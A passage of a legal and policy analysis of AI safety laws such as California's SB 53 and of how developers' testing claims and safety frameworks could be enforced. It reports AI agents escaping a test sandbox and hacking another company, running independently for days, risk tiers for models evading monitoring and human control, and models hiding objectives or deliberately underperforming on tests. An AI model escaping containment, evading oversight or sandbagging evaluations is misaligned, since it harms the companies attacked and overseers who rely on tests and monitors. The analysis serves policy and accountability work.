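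OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how a developer can limit what it promises. OpenAI designated it as its framework under SB 53 and wrote that the document was designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept its better-known framework separate, partly to cover practices that go beyond the law.

If a developer breaks a promise that appears only in its more ambitious voluntary policy, it can argue that it has still complied with its SB 53 framework. But lying about the broken promise is legally risky, because the ban covers any material statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The false sentence about biology tests could be unlawful even if the developer had listed those tests only in its voluntary policy.

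A developer might also decide to talk less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where the law doesn't require it to say anything. Outsiders would then learn less about these risks, since much of what they know comes from what developers volunteer. The good-faith exception reduces the legal risk of speaking, and developers must still disclose some information about released models in the transparency report. It is too early to know whether developers have become more guarded.

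### The missing risk tiers for Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the accusation concerned a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had not published the risk tiers from its Frontier Governance Framework for any of the three.

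The framework covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Three of these categories have three tiers. For example, a model at Tier 2 for loss of control can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations. At Tier 3, monitoring the model and its written reasoning can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

Forlini writes that, under the framework, OpenAI will assign each new model a tier in every category, but OpenAI's wording is weaker. The company wrote that it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", and that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither statement is an express promise to publish a tier. OpenAI also listed no tiers for harmful manipulation and called the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except those for risks related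 to AI self-improvement.

SB 53 gives the Midas Project a better argument because it requires the transparency report to include the results of assessments under the framework. If OpenAI gave Astra a loss-of-control tier, that tier looks like a result, and the company would need a good reason for leaving it out. If OpenAI never assigned a tier, it would have to explain why doing so wasn't appropriate or practicable. That would be hard to do, since it released Astra only six weeks after disclosing that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company.

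OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

This answer works well for cyber offense. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That description is very close to Tier 3 in the other framework, so readers could infer the tier.

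The answer is less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. But according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), Astra's system card discusses people's ability to control the model and describes real-time monitoring for misaligned behavior. A change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests six days after release. OpenAI could argue that this material is the summary the law requires, even though it doesn't use the framework's labels.

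According to Capital, the Midas Project replied that without a tier, outsiders can't tell whether Astra has the safeguards the framework requires for its level of risk. But publishing the tier would not have settled the question, because OpenAI didn't list separate safeguards for each tier and instead promised to tailor them to the model "as appropriate".

The Midas Project therefore has an arguable case that OpenAI left out the result of a required assessment, and a weaker case that it broke a promise to publish tiers. If a court agreed and counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting each of the four categories separately would raise it to $12 million.

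No official response to the allegation appears to have become public by early December. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, but The Vanguard USA describes it as an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The Midas Project can't seek the penalty itself, so a judge may never decide whether its allegation was right.

### Why the July attack fell outside the reporting rule

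California told OpenAI's critics little about the missing tiers. It did say that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers four kinds of event:

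- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to produce this behavior doesn't count.

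The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. The item about deception comes closest to fitting. But breaking out of a sandbox isn't necessarily deceiving the developer, and OpenAI could argue that it designed the test to bring out hacking. The state might have answered that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside the sandbox, not to elicit an attack on a real company.

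The Assembly analysis shows that, before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, which helps explain the gap. The transparency-report duty didn't fill it, because that duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to others, and OpenAI was still testing these models internally.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the hack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. That seems right for the attack itself, but the law may still restrict what OpenAI can say about its testing. The ban on false statements isn't limited to released models, and a framework has to address the risk of models circumventing oversight inside the company.

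Two months before the attack, OpenAI wrote in its governance framework, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." "Restricted egress" means limits on outgoing connections. If OpenAI ran the July test without those limits, the state could argue that the statement was misleading and that the company had broken its framework. If the limits were in place and the agents broke through them, the statement might still have been true.

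### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law, which it had once opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's request that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

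This would cover the kind of testing that led to the July attack. But the quoted request includes no duty to tell the public, or even the state, what the monitoring finds. A developer could monitor its models carefully and still misdescribe the results, although the existing ban on false statements might then apply.

The proposal could also help OpenAI against its competitors. OpenAI said stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026). Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specializes in AI control systems, told Fortune that competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. This is a reason to check whether smaller developers would face duties designed around OpenAI's resources, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

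WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the September signing deadline ended the legislative session. No amendment to the reporting rule appears to have passed before then. Governor Gavin Newsom did sign SB 813, which creates a framework for organizations that independently assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

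On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that go much further. According to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes these as recommendations for legislation, so they create no duties yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide whether to pursue them.

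A state baseline would solve much of the problem with developers writing their own standards. If the law required eight named biology tests, the hypothetical developer couldn't reduce its obligations by removing four of them from its framework.

Even without new legislation, California has to decide how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to verify their claims. According to the report, how well this works will depend on choices such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

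The level of detail in a framework matters most for false testing claims. The state could press developers to name their tests and specify what result would cross each threshold, which would make a false claim much easier to identify. But SB 53 doesn't clearly let officials reject a framework for being too general, and a developer that gives more detail creates more ways to break the law. Asking for detail would work better if every large developer had to provide it.

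From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Without updates, a company that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside the law.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information about them, starting in 2027. This may encourage candor and protect security, but outsiders won't be able to compare an individual report with the developer's public statements, so officials would have to notice any contradiction themselves. The Carnegie report therefore argues that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

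### New York, Illinois and the threat from Washington

The Carnegie report notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the three state laws with the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | False safety statements | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Banned since January 2026 | No audit required | $1 million per violation |
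| New York RAISE Act | Banned from January 2027 | No audit required | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Banned from 2027 | Audits from 2028 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Fines for misleading answers to the European Commission's formal requests | The Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

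Higher penalties for repeat violations address one weakness of California's law, though $3 million is still small for a leading developer. The Illinois audits may make more difference, because an auditor who compares the framework with the test records could discover the four missing tests. California's attorney general might never learn of them unless an employee came forward. New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

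If the hypothetical developer made its false claim to the public in 2027, all three states might be able to penalize it for the same statement. Three penalties of $1 million would make lying more expensive, but they would still total much less than a large developer could earn by releasing a model early.

The federal government could remove these state laws. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025 to help create a uniform national policy. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, objected that the federal government was doing nothing about AI and telling the states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

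An executive order can't by itself override a state law. Congress would have to pass a statute that does so, or a federal agency would have to use authority Congress had already granted. SB 53 expressly provides that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. No federal statute overriding SB 53 appears to have passed by early December 2026.

A future statute might well remove SB 53's special duties but leave ordinary consumer law alone, since consumer law applies to every business. An attorney general worried about this would have good reason to bring claims under both SB 53 and consumer law over the same false statement. Congress could instead adopt California's approach nationwide. Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, and OpenAI has suggested that state laws could serve as a model for one.

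### How the European Union makes a voluntary code matter

The EU combines binding duties with a voluntary code. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

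The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties. A company can choose whether to sign, but it has to comply with the Act either way. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to do so by other means.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the public summary of the safety framework the company maintains under the Code. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for compliance and promised to write a plan to correct any breach of the Code it finds. Breaking the Code doesn't automatically lead to a fine, but a company that relies on the Code to show it meets its legal duties loses much of that evidence if it hasn't followed the Code.

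The European Commission has been able to fine these providers under Article 101 of the Act since August 2026. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, refuses to give the Commission access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

Suppose the invented developer has annual turnover of €10 billion, and the Commission formally asks which biology tests it ran. If the developer repeats its false statement, the Commission could fine it up to €300 million. The Commission wouldn't have to prove intent, because negligence is enough. The fine must still be proportionate, and the Commission takes into account any commitments the developer made in the Code.

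This rule on misleading information wouldn't apply if the false sentence appeared only on the developer's website, because the developer wouldn't have given it to the Commission in response to a request. The Commission could still investigate whether running only four tests broke the duty to evaluate the model properly, but that case would be about inadequate testing and might require agreement on how much testing was enough.

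European consumer law may cover the public claim instead. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by telling them it follows a code of conduct and then breaking one of the code's commitments. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect the average consumer's choices. A promise to run eight named tests could count as firm far more easily than a promise to use appropriate safeguards. But a national authority, like the FTC, would have difficulty showing that the tests mattered to people choosing a chatbot.

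## How do vague and frequently revised standards affect enforcement?

European consumer law protects people who relied on a code of conduct only if the broken commitment was firm and verifiable. American courts often reach a similar result, so a developer's promise of "appropriate safeguards" contains very little that anyone can enforce. A developer can also make a clear promise and then revise it before compliance becomes inconvenient.

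### Safety statements that are too general to mislead

Lawyers use "puffery" for praise or aspiration so general that a court will not treat it as a statement of fact. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (Cabranes, 2019), a federal appeals court applied this idea to a health insurer's claims about following rules. Cigna had bought a company that sold Medicare plans. Cigna told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. Its ethics pamphlet said employees had a responsibility to act with integrity.

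Between April 2014 and December 2015, the agency that runs Medicare sent Cigna more than 75 notices about compliance failures. In January 2016 it stopped the company from enrolling new Medicare customers, and Cigna's shares fell from $140.13 to $135.85 over four days. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5 over Cigna's statements about compliance and lost. The court held that the statements were too generic for any reasonable investor to read them as an assurance that Cigna was actually complying. Cigna had also surrounded some of them with warnings that the rules were complex and kept changing, which suggested caution rather than confidence.

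Cabranes contrasted this with *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014), in which the same court let investors sue a Chinese solar-panel maker. Jinkosolar had described its pollution-control equipment and said environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day at its factories. Accident figures can also be specific enough to support a lawsuit. Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors that its accident rate was low before an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Investors alleged that the real rate was higher, and in 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia allowed their case to proceed.

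The law firm Dorsey (2019) observed that the Cigna ruling effectively gave companies guidance on how to describe their compliance policies. An AI developer's lawyers could use the same guidance. The law gives developers a reason to choose a vague statement like "We devote significant resources to safety," which carries almost no legal risk, over saying that a monitoring team works around the clock, which a plaintiff could check.

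This protection has limits. In the Southern District of New York's *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig* (2019), a jewelry company argued that the Cigna decision barred investors from suing over a code of conduct. A&O Shearman's *Southern District of New York denies motion for judgment on the pleadings* explains that the judge disagreed because she read Cigna as setting no automatic rule about such codes. Signet's code said that it based employment decisions solely on merit, while investors alleged that managers had tied promotions to sexual favors. A general statement can become misleading when the company's conduct directly contradicts it.

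OpenAI has made both vague and exact safety statements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said that recent developments had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards, which is close to puffery. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a much more exact rule from the same announcement. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false positive, OpenAI immediately halts the process that triggered it. Anyone with the logs could check whether a process had kept running past that limit.

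### Certifying compliance with everything

Vague certifications are also hard to enforce under the False Claims Act. PubKGroup's *Certification of Compliance with “Obey All Laws” Language Too Vague* describes a contractor's certification that it obeys all applicable laws as too vague to support claims under the Act. A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Conner v. Salina Regional Health Center* (2008). A Kansas hospital had certified in its annual Medicare cost report that its services complied with health care laws and regulations. The court refused to hold that this sweeping certification made every regulatory breach a fraud.

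Almost every large organization breaks some rule each year, so a certificate of compliance with every rule is almost always false. The government also cannot tell from it which requirement mattered to the payment. A developer's certificate that it "complies with all applicable safety policies" would have the same weaknesses. The certificate in *Permenter* was much easier to test because it referred to criteria such as unique user identities and encryption strength.

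Ambiguity, where a statement has two or more possible meanings, is a weaker defense than vagueness, where it has no definite meaning. After *SuperValu*, a company that knew what a phrase in a rule was supposed to mean cannot avoid liability under the False Claims Act by having its lawyers find another reasonable meaning later. The defense should be weaker still for a developer that wrote the phrase itself, since it would struggle to claim that it had to guess what the phrase meant.

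Other laws can also make the speaker responsible for ambiguity. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a seller whose claim conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers is liable if either meaning is false. Courts often interpret unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them. Criminal law is more lenient toward the speaker, because prosecutors have to prove he knew the statement was false in the sense he intended.

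### One sentence at three levels of precision

The hypothetical developer that ran four of its eight biology tests could have described its testing in several ways.

| Wording | What would make it false | Could a court test it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We rigorously test our models for biological risk before release." | Running no serious tests at all | Barely |
| "Before release we completed our biological-misuse tests and the model stayed below our threshold." | Skipping a test, if readers can tell which tests are "ours" | Yes, if the developer had published a list and a threshold |
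| "From 3 to 7 March we ran all eight tests in version 2.1 of our framework on the release model. Its highest score was 71%, counting refusals as correct. Our threshold is 80%." | A wrong date, number of tests, version, model or score | Yes |

The first sentence is probably puffery if the developer ran four tests. The second depends on how "our" is interpreted. Without a published list, the developer could say that its biological-misuse tests were the four it ran, but it would then have to explain any internal document that listed eight tests.

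The third sentence would be plainly false. It also specifies how to score refusals, which can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. But some conclusions cannot be this exact. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that deciding whether a model has reached a threshold involves "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. That is reasonable because eight test scores may not capture everything experts know about a model. The developer can still report the scores exactly and label the conclusion as a judgment. A court could then check the scores even if it deferred to the judgment.

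### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, a disagreement over the company's Preparedness Framework depended on which column of a table contained a phrase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said this was the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't sure the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three tests that served as warning signs.

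The framework's table has columns for capability thresholds, associated risks and safeguards. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. That column doesn't mention autonomy, but in the risk column OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

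*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's argument that the High rating alone triggered the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

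OpenAI's interpretation has some support in the text. The third column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and it makes sense to require a safeguard only when the risk it addresses is present. But other parts of the framework support the Midas Project's interpretation. A second table says that if a model with long-range autonomy is High in any tracked category, OpenAI will require a report on misalignment safeguards. On OpenAI's interpretation, the cybersecurity row adds fairly little to that rule. The framework also lists lack of autonomous capability as an argument OpenAI can make to show that its protections against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests OpenAI should have documented the model's lack of autonomy as part of meeting the requirement, instead of using it to avoid the requirement.

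An outside analysis of the April 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is modest evidence of how a careful reader understood the clause before anyone had reason to dispute it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote in February that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. On balance, the Midas Project's interpretation is better, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

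The choice of interpretation would probably decide a case. If the framework required misalignment safeguards, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had them, because it admitted in the system card that its monitoring was not good enough for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The monitoring worked after the fact, so it could not stop a model from doing harm.

Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, the company had to decide whether the model was autonomous while conceding that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The evidence was mixed. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but on autonomy it accepted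 that the model had not demonstrated the ability. A developer can choose different burdens of proof for different risks, but it should state in its framework which one applies.

OpenAI's account of its "intended meaning" is also a factual claim about what its staff meant in 2025. Drafts and emails could support that claim, or they could show that staff had planned to apply the safeguards to every model rated High and changed their minds when the model was nearly ready.

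### What followed the dispute

California's attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December. In May, OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework. That document defines its second cybersecurity tier in almost the same words that the voluntary Preparedness Framework uses for its High level, but it does not specifically require added misalignment safeguards. The disputed clause stayed in the Preparedness Framework.

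The dispute resumed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project pointed out that the models had operated independently for days and asked where the safeguards were now. This evidence came from newer models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, but it weakens any later claim that the missing condition still excused OpenAI.

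Experts also told Nolan that the July models seemed to have reached Critical. One definition of Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston thought it was unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face attack were severe enough. The framework's other definition omits that phrase but requires "novel" strategies against "hardened" targets, and lawyers could argue about both words.

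The consequence of a Critical rating is also unclear. The framework says that OpenAI will halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards for that level. Read literally, this would let OpenAI end the halt by writing a standard. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, which suggests that they must also work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence in August that its next model, Astra, might be Critical. It kept its largest planned training runs on hold but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. To rule on whether OpenAI had halted "further development", a judge would have to decide whether the smaller runs counted as development.

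### What a revision can undo

A revision does not make an earlier false statement true. If the invented developer publishes its false sentence on 1 March and corrects it on 1 April, the correction protects later readers, but a customer who signed a contract on 15 March still relied on the false version. But a plaintiff cannot assume that new wording is an admission that the old wording was false. Cigna dropped its claim about "established policies and procedures" from its next annual report, and Cabranes thought the change probably reflected new uncertainty about health care law.

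Withdrawing a promise about the future is usually lawful if nobody gave anything in return for it. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if it could not make its safeguards adequate for a more capable model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

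Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors kept going. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever triggering a response. Kaplan may be right, but a company is most likely to need a pause pledge when competitors are close behind, so a pledge that stops applying in that situation gives the public little protection.

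The legal consequences of the change were probably small. Anthropic announced it openly, and people who bought shares in November did so under the new policy. But if Anthropic had advertised the old pledge in January while secretly training a model that should have triggered it, the advertisement would have been misleading at the time, whatever the company wrote in February.

A third kind of revision changes a standard just before it would apply. Suppose the invented developer's model scores 83% on a biology test with an 80% threshold. The developer raises the threshold to 85% the next day and announces that the model "stayed below our threshold". The statement is literally true, but most readers would assume the threshold was set before the test. The FTC could treat the omission as deceptive, and investors could call the statement a half-truth. A deception claim would be much weaker if the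 developer disclosed the change and the score.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that level's protections. The company recorded the change in its policy, but readers had little time to object before the release. OpenAI gave more warning, writing in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to eWeek, by August 2026 OpenAI had evidence that Astra might have reached that level and was still preparing the next version of the framework.

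### OpenAI's clause on competitors

A developer can also write permission to relax its safeguards into its framework. The April 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

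OpenAI argues that a rival's unsafe release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. There is some logic to this, since refusing to help criminals achieves less if they can already get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI judges for itself whether most of these conditions hold, and two developers with similar clauses could each use the other's decision to justify relaxing their own safeguards.

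Critics think the framework as a whole binds OpenAI very loosely (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*). The text partly supports this view. OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations, and the company describes its detailed safeguards as illustrations, not a definitive checklist. But the framework clearly requires OpenAI to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. If internal records showed that OpenAI had relaxed a safeguard because of a competitor and told nobody, the silence would be hard to explain innocently.

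The same revision contributed to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy from the risks it tracks most closely to a list of research topics, saying it did not yet understand the threat well enough. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that autonomy was emerging rapidly. Ten months later, OpenAI's defense depended on the model's lack of autonomy, which the company still had no robust way to test.

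### Which version binds?

For a statement about completed tests, the relevant version of the standard is normally the one readers would have thought the developer meant at the time. An investor can rely on what was public at the time of purchase. A customer can enforce the version named in its contract, but many contracts let the seller update its policies.

SB 53 makes enforcement harder because it gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and the reasons for the change. A developer could revise its framework on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the revision on 30 June. For four weeks, the public would be reading a standard the developer no longer followed. The state could argue that leaving the old text online was misleading, but requiring developers to publish changes before they take effect would avoid that argument.

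The nearest precedents are FTC privacy cases. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting out that information, including the ages and sex of customers' children, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the original promise had become false, that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair, and that the company had failed to notify customers of the change as it had promised. Gateway settled in 2004, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing to get customers' consent before applying material policy changes to information it had already collected.

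The FTC made a similar allegation against Facebook in 2011, after the company changed its privacy settings and exposed information that users had chosen to keep private. Neither case prevented a company from adopting a weaker policy for information it collected later.

By analogy with Gateway, a developer can probably announce weaker testing for its next model. It would face more legal risk if it sold a year's access under a promise to repeat its biology tests after every update, then removed the promise in the sixth month while customers were still paying. The analogy is imperfect because Gateway's customers had handed over information they could not take back, while an AI customer can often cancel. Someone who never bought the model has no earlier purchase for the old promise to protect, even though they may face the same danger from it.

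### When revision is justified

Developers have a good reason to change their tests, because the tests become too easy as models improve. In July 2025, OpenAI removed cybersecurity challenges that had become trivial, and added new simulated attacks several times over the following months. A developer that had to keep using its 2023 tests could truthfully report results that were no longer of much use for judging how dangerous its models were.

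Changing a test can also change the result without any change in the model. OpenAI lists 15 simulated attack scenarios in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, four of them new. The earlier GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight of the 11 older scenarios, or 73%, but failed all four new ones, so its score on the full set was 53%. If a developer had set a danger threshold of 60%, adding the harder scenarios would have moved the same model from above it to below it. Other developers could make this effect visible, as OpenAI did, by running older models on new scenarios and marking which ones they added.

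The scientific argument for revising standards justifies new tests much better than it justifies weaker consequences. If researchers discover that a virology quiz no longer measures anything useful, that is a reason to replace the quiz, but not to stop publishing results or drop a promised pause. Anthropic justified dropping its pause pledge partly by pointing to competition, which is a strategic reason and deserves a different kind of scrutiny. A court can determine whether the company disclosed its strategy, but will rarely be able to judge whether the strategy was wise.

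### How to write a standard that people can enforce

Version numbers are the easiest improvement to make. If a developer writes in its system card that "we followed version 2.1, dated 10 January", this prevents a later argument about which text it meant, as long as the old version stays online. Version numbers don't stop a developer from issuing version 2.2 the night before a release.

A notice period would help more. A developer could promise that any relaxation will apply only to models whose formal testing begins at least 30 days after it publishes the change. Stricter rules could take effect immediately. In the earlier example, the model that scored 83% would still fail the 80% threshold, and the developer could use 85% only for a later model. If the developer discovered that the original test was defective, it could publish the results under both versions and explain the problem. The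 notice period would sometimes delay a useful release, but a threshold doesn't constrain a developer that can change it after seeing the score.

Written reasons for changing a standard are useful to enforcers because they can be proven false. If a developer says it dropped a test because scientists had found it unreliable, an email saying "we'll miss the launch date" would be strong evidence of deception. But reasons can be as vague as promises, and readers learn almost nothing from one like "to reflect evolving best practices." A rule should therefore require the developer to identify the evidence behind the change and to state whether the old version would have blocked any model then in development.

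A developer can give up more control by referring to a specific dated edition of an outside standard. Federal agencies already do this when they adopt a private technical standard in a regulation, and later editions don't apply until the agency amends the rule. The government also issued the criteria for health-record software in dated editions, so a plaintiff could compare a product with a text that the vendor could not rewrite.

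No outside standard yet covers AI misuse tests adequately. ISO/IEC 42001 and AEF-1 both concern procedures, and neither sets a passing score for a biology test. Until an adequate standard exists, the notice period is the most useful of these remedies, because a developer can adopt it alone and it addresses the change that is hardest to challenge in court.

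## How could anyone show that a testing claim is false?

Outsiders may be unable to check a testing claim, even one that gives exact dates, versions and scores, because the developer holds the test logs. Whoever sues usually has to prove that the claim is false, so missing evidence helps the developer. How hard it is to prove a claim false depends on whether the developer skipped a test, ran it and misreported the result, or reported the result accurately but drew a conclusion that it doesn't support.

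### Skipped tests and misreported results

A skipped test is fairly easy to prove once someone can see the developer's records. Running a biology test on a model produces transcripts, computing bills and perhaps invoices from the experts who graded the answers. If four of the hypothetical developer's eight tests left no such records, a court could infer that those four were never run.

The developer might say it had lost the logs. A federal judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable, but only if the developer intended to keep them from the other side and should already have been preserving them for a lawsuit. A developer that routinely deleted its logs before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit would not face this presumption.

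Misreporting is harder to prove because the published number may be genuine. Suppose a model's score varies between runs and falls below the danger threshold in one run out of five. Ten runs would then have an 89% chance of producing at least one safe-looking score. A developer that publishes only that score has reported a real result, so a critic would need the other nine to show that it is misleading. The critic would also need to know why the developer discarded them, since there can be a good reason to discard a run, such as wrong settings.

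Outsiders can sometimes repeat a test on the released model. A very different score is evidence of misreporting, although the developer could reply that it had tested an earlier version or switched off some safeguards. A matching score wouldn't prove that the developer ran the test, because an invented number can be roughly right.

### Accurate results that don't support the conclusion

Even complete logs might not be enough to show whether a model is safe. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes claims that behavioral tests can support from claims they can't. A behavioral test examines what a model does in response to prompts or tasks. It can show that a model has a particular ability or measure how often its answers are biased, but it can't show that the model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides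 one during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. This problem gets worse as models become better at recognizing tests.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true.

It isn't clear whether behavioral tests can establish that a model falls below a biological-risk threshold. The paper accepts that such tests are often good enough for narrow limits on capability, but it also lists "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims they can't establish. A high score on a difficult biology test is good evidence of dangerous knowledge, but a low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the testers prompted it badly or that it deliberately underperformed.

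One objection is that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices using tests and statistics, without demanding certainty. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand much better how those products fail than how AI systems do, and that physics and chemistry limit what the products can do. I find this reply persuasive for hidden objectives but less so for biology tests, where experts can at least name the skills that worry them.

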